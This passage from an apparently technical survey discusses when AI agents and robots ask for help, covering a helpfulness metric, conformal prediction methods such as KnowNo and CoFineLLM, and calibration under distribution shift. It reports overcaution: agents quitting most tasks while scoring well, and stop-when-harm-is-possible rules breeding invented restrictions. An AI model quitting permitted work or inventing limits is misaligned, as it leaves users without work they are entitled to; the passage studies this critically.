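More importantly, the helpfulness score does not measure how many tasks the agents finished. An agent that quits a risky, ambiguous task to ask for clarification gets 2 points out of 3, while one that completes it dangerously can get 0. Claude 4 Sonnet could therefore quit nearly three quarters of its tasks and score almost the same as before. This is a reasonable way to value a justified question, but it doesn't measure how much work the user still has to do.

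Unlike the paired abstention tests in an earlier section, the test also had no matching set of complete requests, so it can't show whether the agents would quit even when they had everything they needed. That matters because a rule to stop whenever harm is possible could encourage the invented restrictions found in OptionWorld. For an agent that runs for weeks, a safer version of the rule would have it record which fact is missing, who can supply it and when to try again.

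### Asking only when the options are unclear

A person can often supply the missing fact, but a robot that asks at every step saves nobody much work. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, use conformal prediction to decide when to ask. This statistical method turns a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. Their system, KnowNo, works as follows:

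1. A language model proposes four possible next actions, and the system adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here."
2. The model gives each option a probability.
3. The system keeps every option whose probability reaches a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. Otherwise, it asks a person to choose from the set.

The robot can use the fifth choice to signal that the right action may be missing from its list, but this helps only if the model gives that choice enough probability.

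The threshold comes from 400 example tasks for which people have marked the right action. To succeed in 90% of tasks, the system sorts the probabilities that the model gave to those right actions and uses roughly the 40th lowest. Suppose the threshold is 0.15, and a user asks the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal one. If the model gives the plastic bowl 0.55 and the metal one 0.30, both are above the threshold, so the robot asks which one to use. If it gives them 0.85 and 0.10, only the plastic bowl is above the threshold, so the robot uses that one.

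For plans with several steps, the system uses the lowest probability the model gave to any correct action in each example plan, so the guarantee applies to the whole plan rather than to each step.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as people answer the robot's questions correctly. A model with poor probabilities gets a lower threshold, so more options enter the set and the robot asks for help more often. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, KnowNo needed 10% to 24% less help than the methods they compared it with.

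The 90% guarantee is an average over all tasks, so it may not hold for any particular kind of task. If 5% of the tasks could start a fire, the robot could get every one of those wrong and still meet its target. The threshold also doesn't account for the stakes. A planner that compared penalties would need a much lower probability of error to ask about the metal bowl than to ask which of two mugs to fetch.

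Raising the target from 90% to 99% lowers the threshold, which lets in more wrong options along with the right ones, so the planner asks more questions. *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) reduces this problem by training the language model with the threshold in mind. If the right action is in the set, training penalizes the most probable wrong action by the amount its probability exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of 0.15 and a wrong action at 0.25, the penalty is 0.10. If the right action is not in the set, this penalty nearly disappears, and training focuses on making the right action more likely.

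The threshold changes as the model learns, so the method recalculates it at regular intervals. Wang and colleagues report that their system asked for help less often than systems trained with other methods. They also report that it performed well in experiments on a real robot with tasks and surroundings unlike those used in training and calibration, although the guarantee doesn't cover such cases.

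### When new tasks differ from the calibration tasks

The guarantee assumes that new tasks come from the same distribution as the example tasks. Suppose the robot's set omits the right action in 5% of kitchen tasks and 30% of workshop tasks. If 80% of the examples come from the kitchen, the average is 10%, as guaranteed. If the robot then moves to a job where 80% of the tasks are in the workshop, the average rises to 25%. The threshold stays the same, so the change of job doesn't by itself make the robot ask for help in the additional cases where the right action is missing.

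Researchers have proposed several remedies, each with a different requirement. One is to reweight the examples, here by counting each workshop example four times as much and each kitchen example a quarter as much, which restores the guarantee for the new mix. This works only if the examples include both kinds of task and only the mix has changed. Reweighting can't help with a garden task, for instance, if there are no garden examples.

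Adaptive methods adjust the threshold as the robot works. They enlarge the sets after a miss and shrink them slightly after each success, so that the long-run miss rate settles at the chosen level. But the system has to find out each time whether its set contained the right answer. This is easy when a robot predicts where a pedestrian will walk, because it sees the answer a second later. It is harder when the robot chooses an action and never learns whether another would have been better. Controlling the long-run rate also doesn't rule out an early miss that can't be undone.

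Robust methods allow for a limited shift. If the probability of every event stays within 5 percentage points of its value in the examples, a robot calibrated to 95% will still succeed at least 90% of the time. *When Environments Shift* (2026) combines robust calibration with generative priors for planning in changed environments. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) addresses a shift that the robot may cause itself. When a robot drives differently, the people around it behave differently, so data collected under the old policy no longer describe the new situation. The paper's method updates the policy repeatedly and uses a robust form of conformal prediction.

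Someone still has to decide how large a shift to prepare for, just as someone has to supply the smoothness limit in safe exploration. Underestimating the shift makes the guarantee false, while allowing for too large a shift makes the planner over-cautious again. For example, a robot with a 90% target that prepares for a shift of 10 percentage points would have to calibrate to 100%, so it would keep every option in the set and ask a person at every step.
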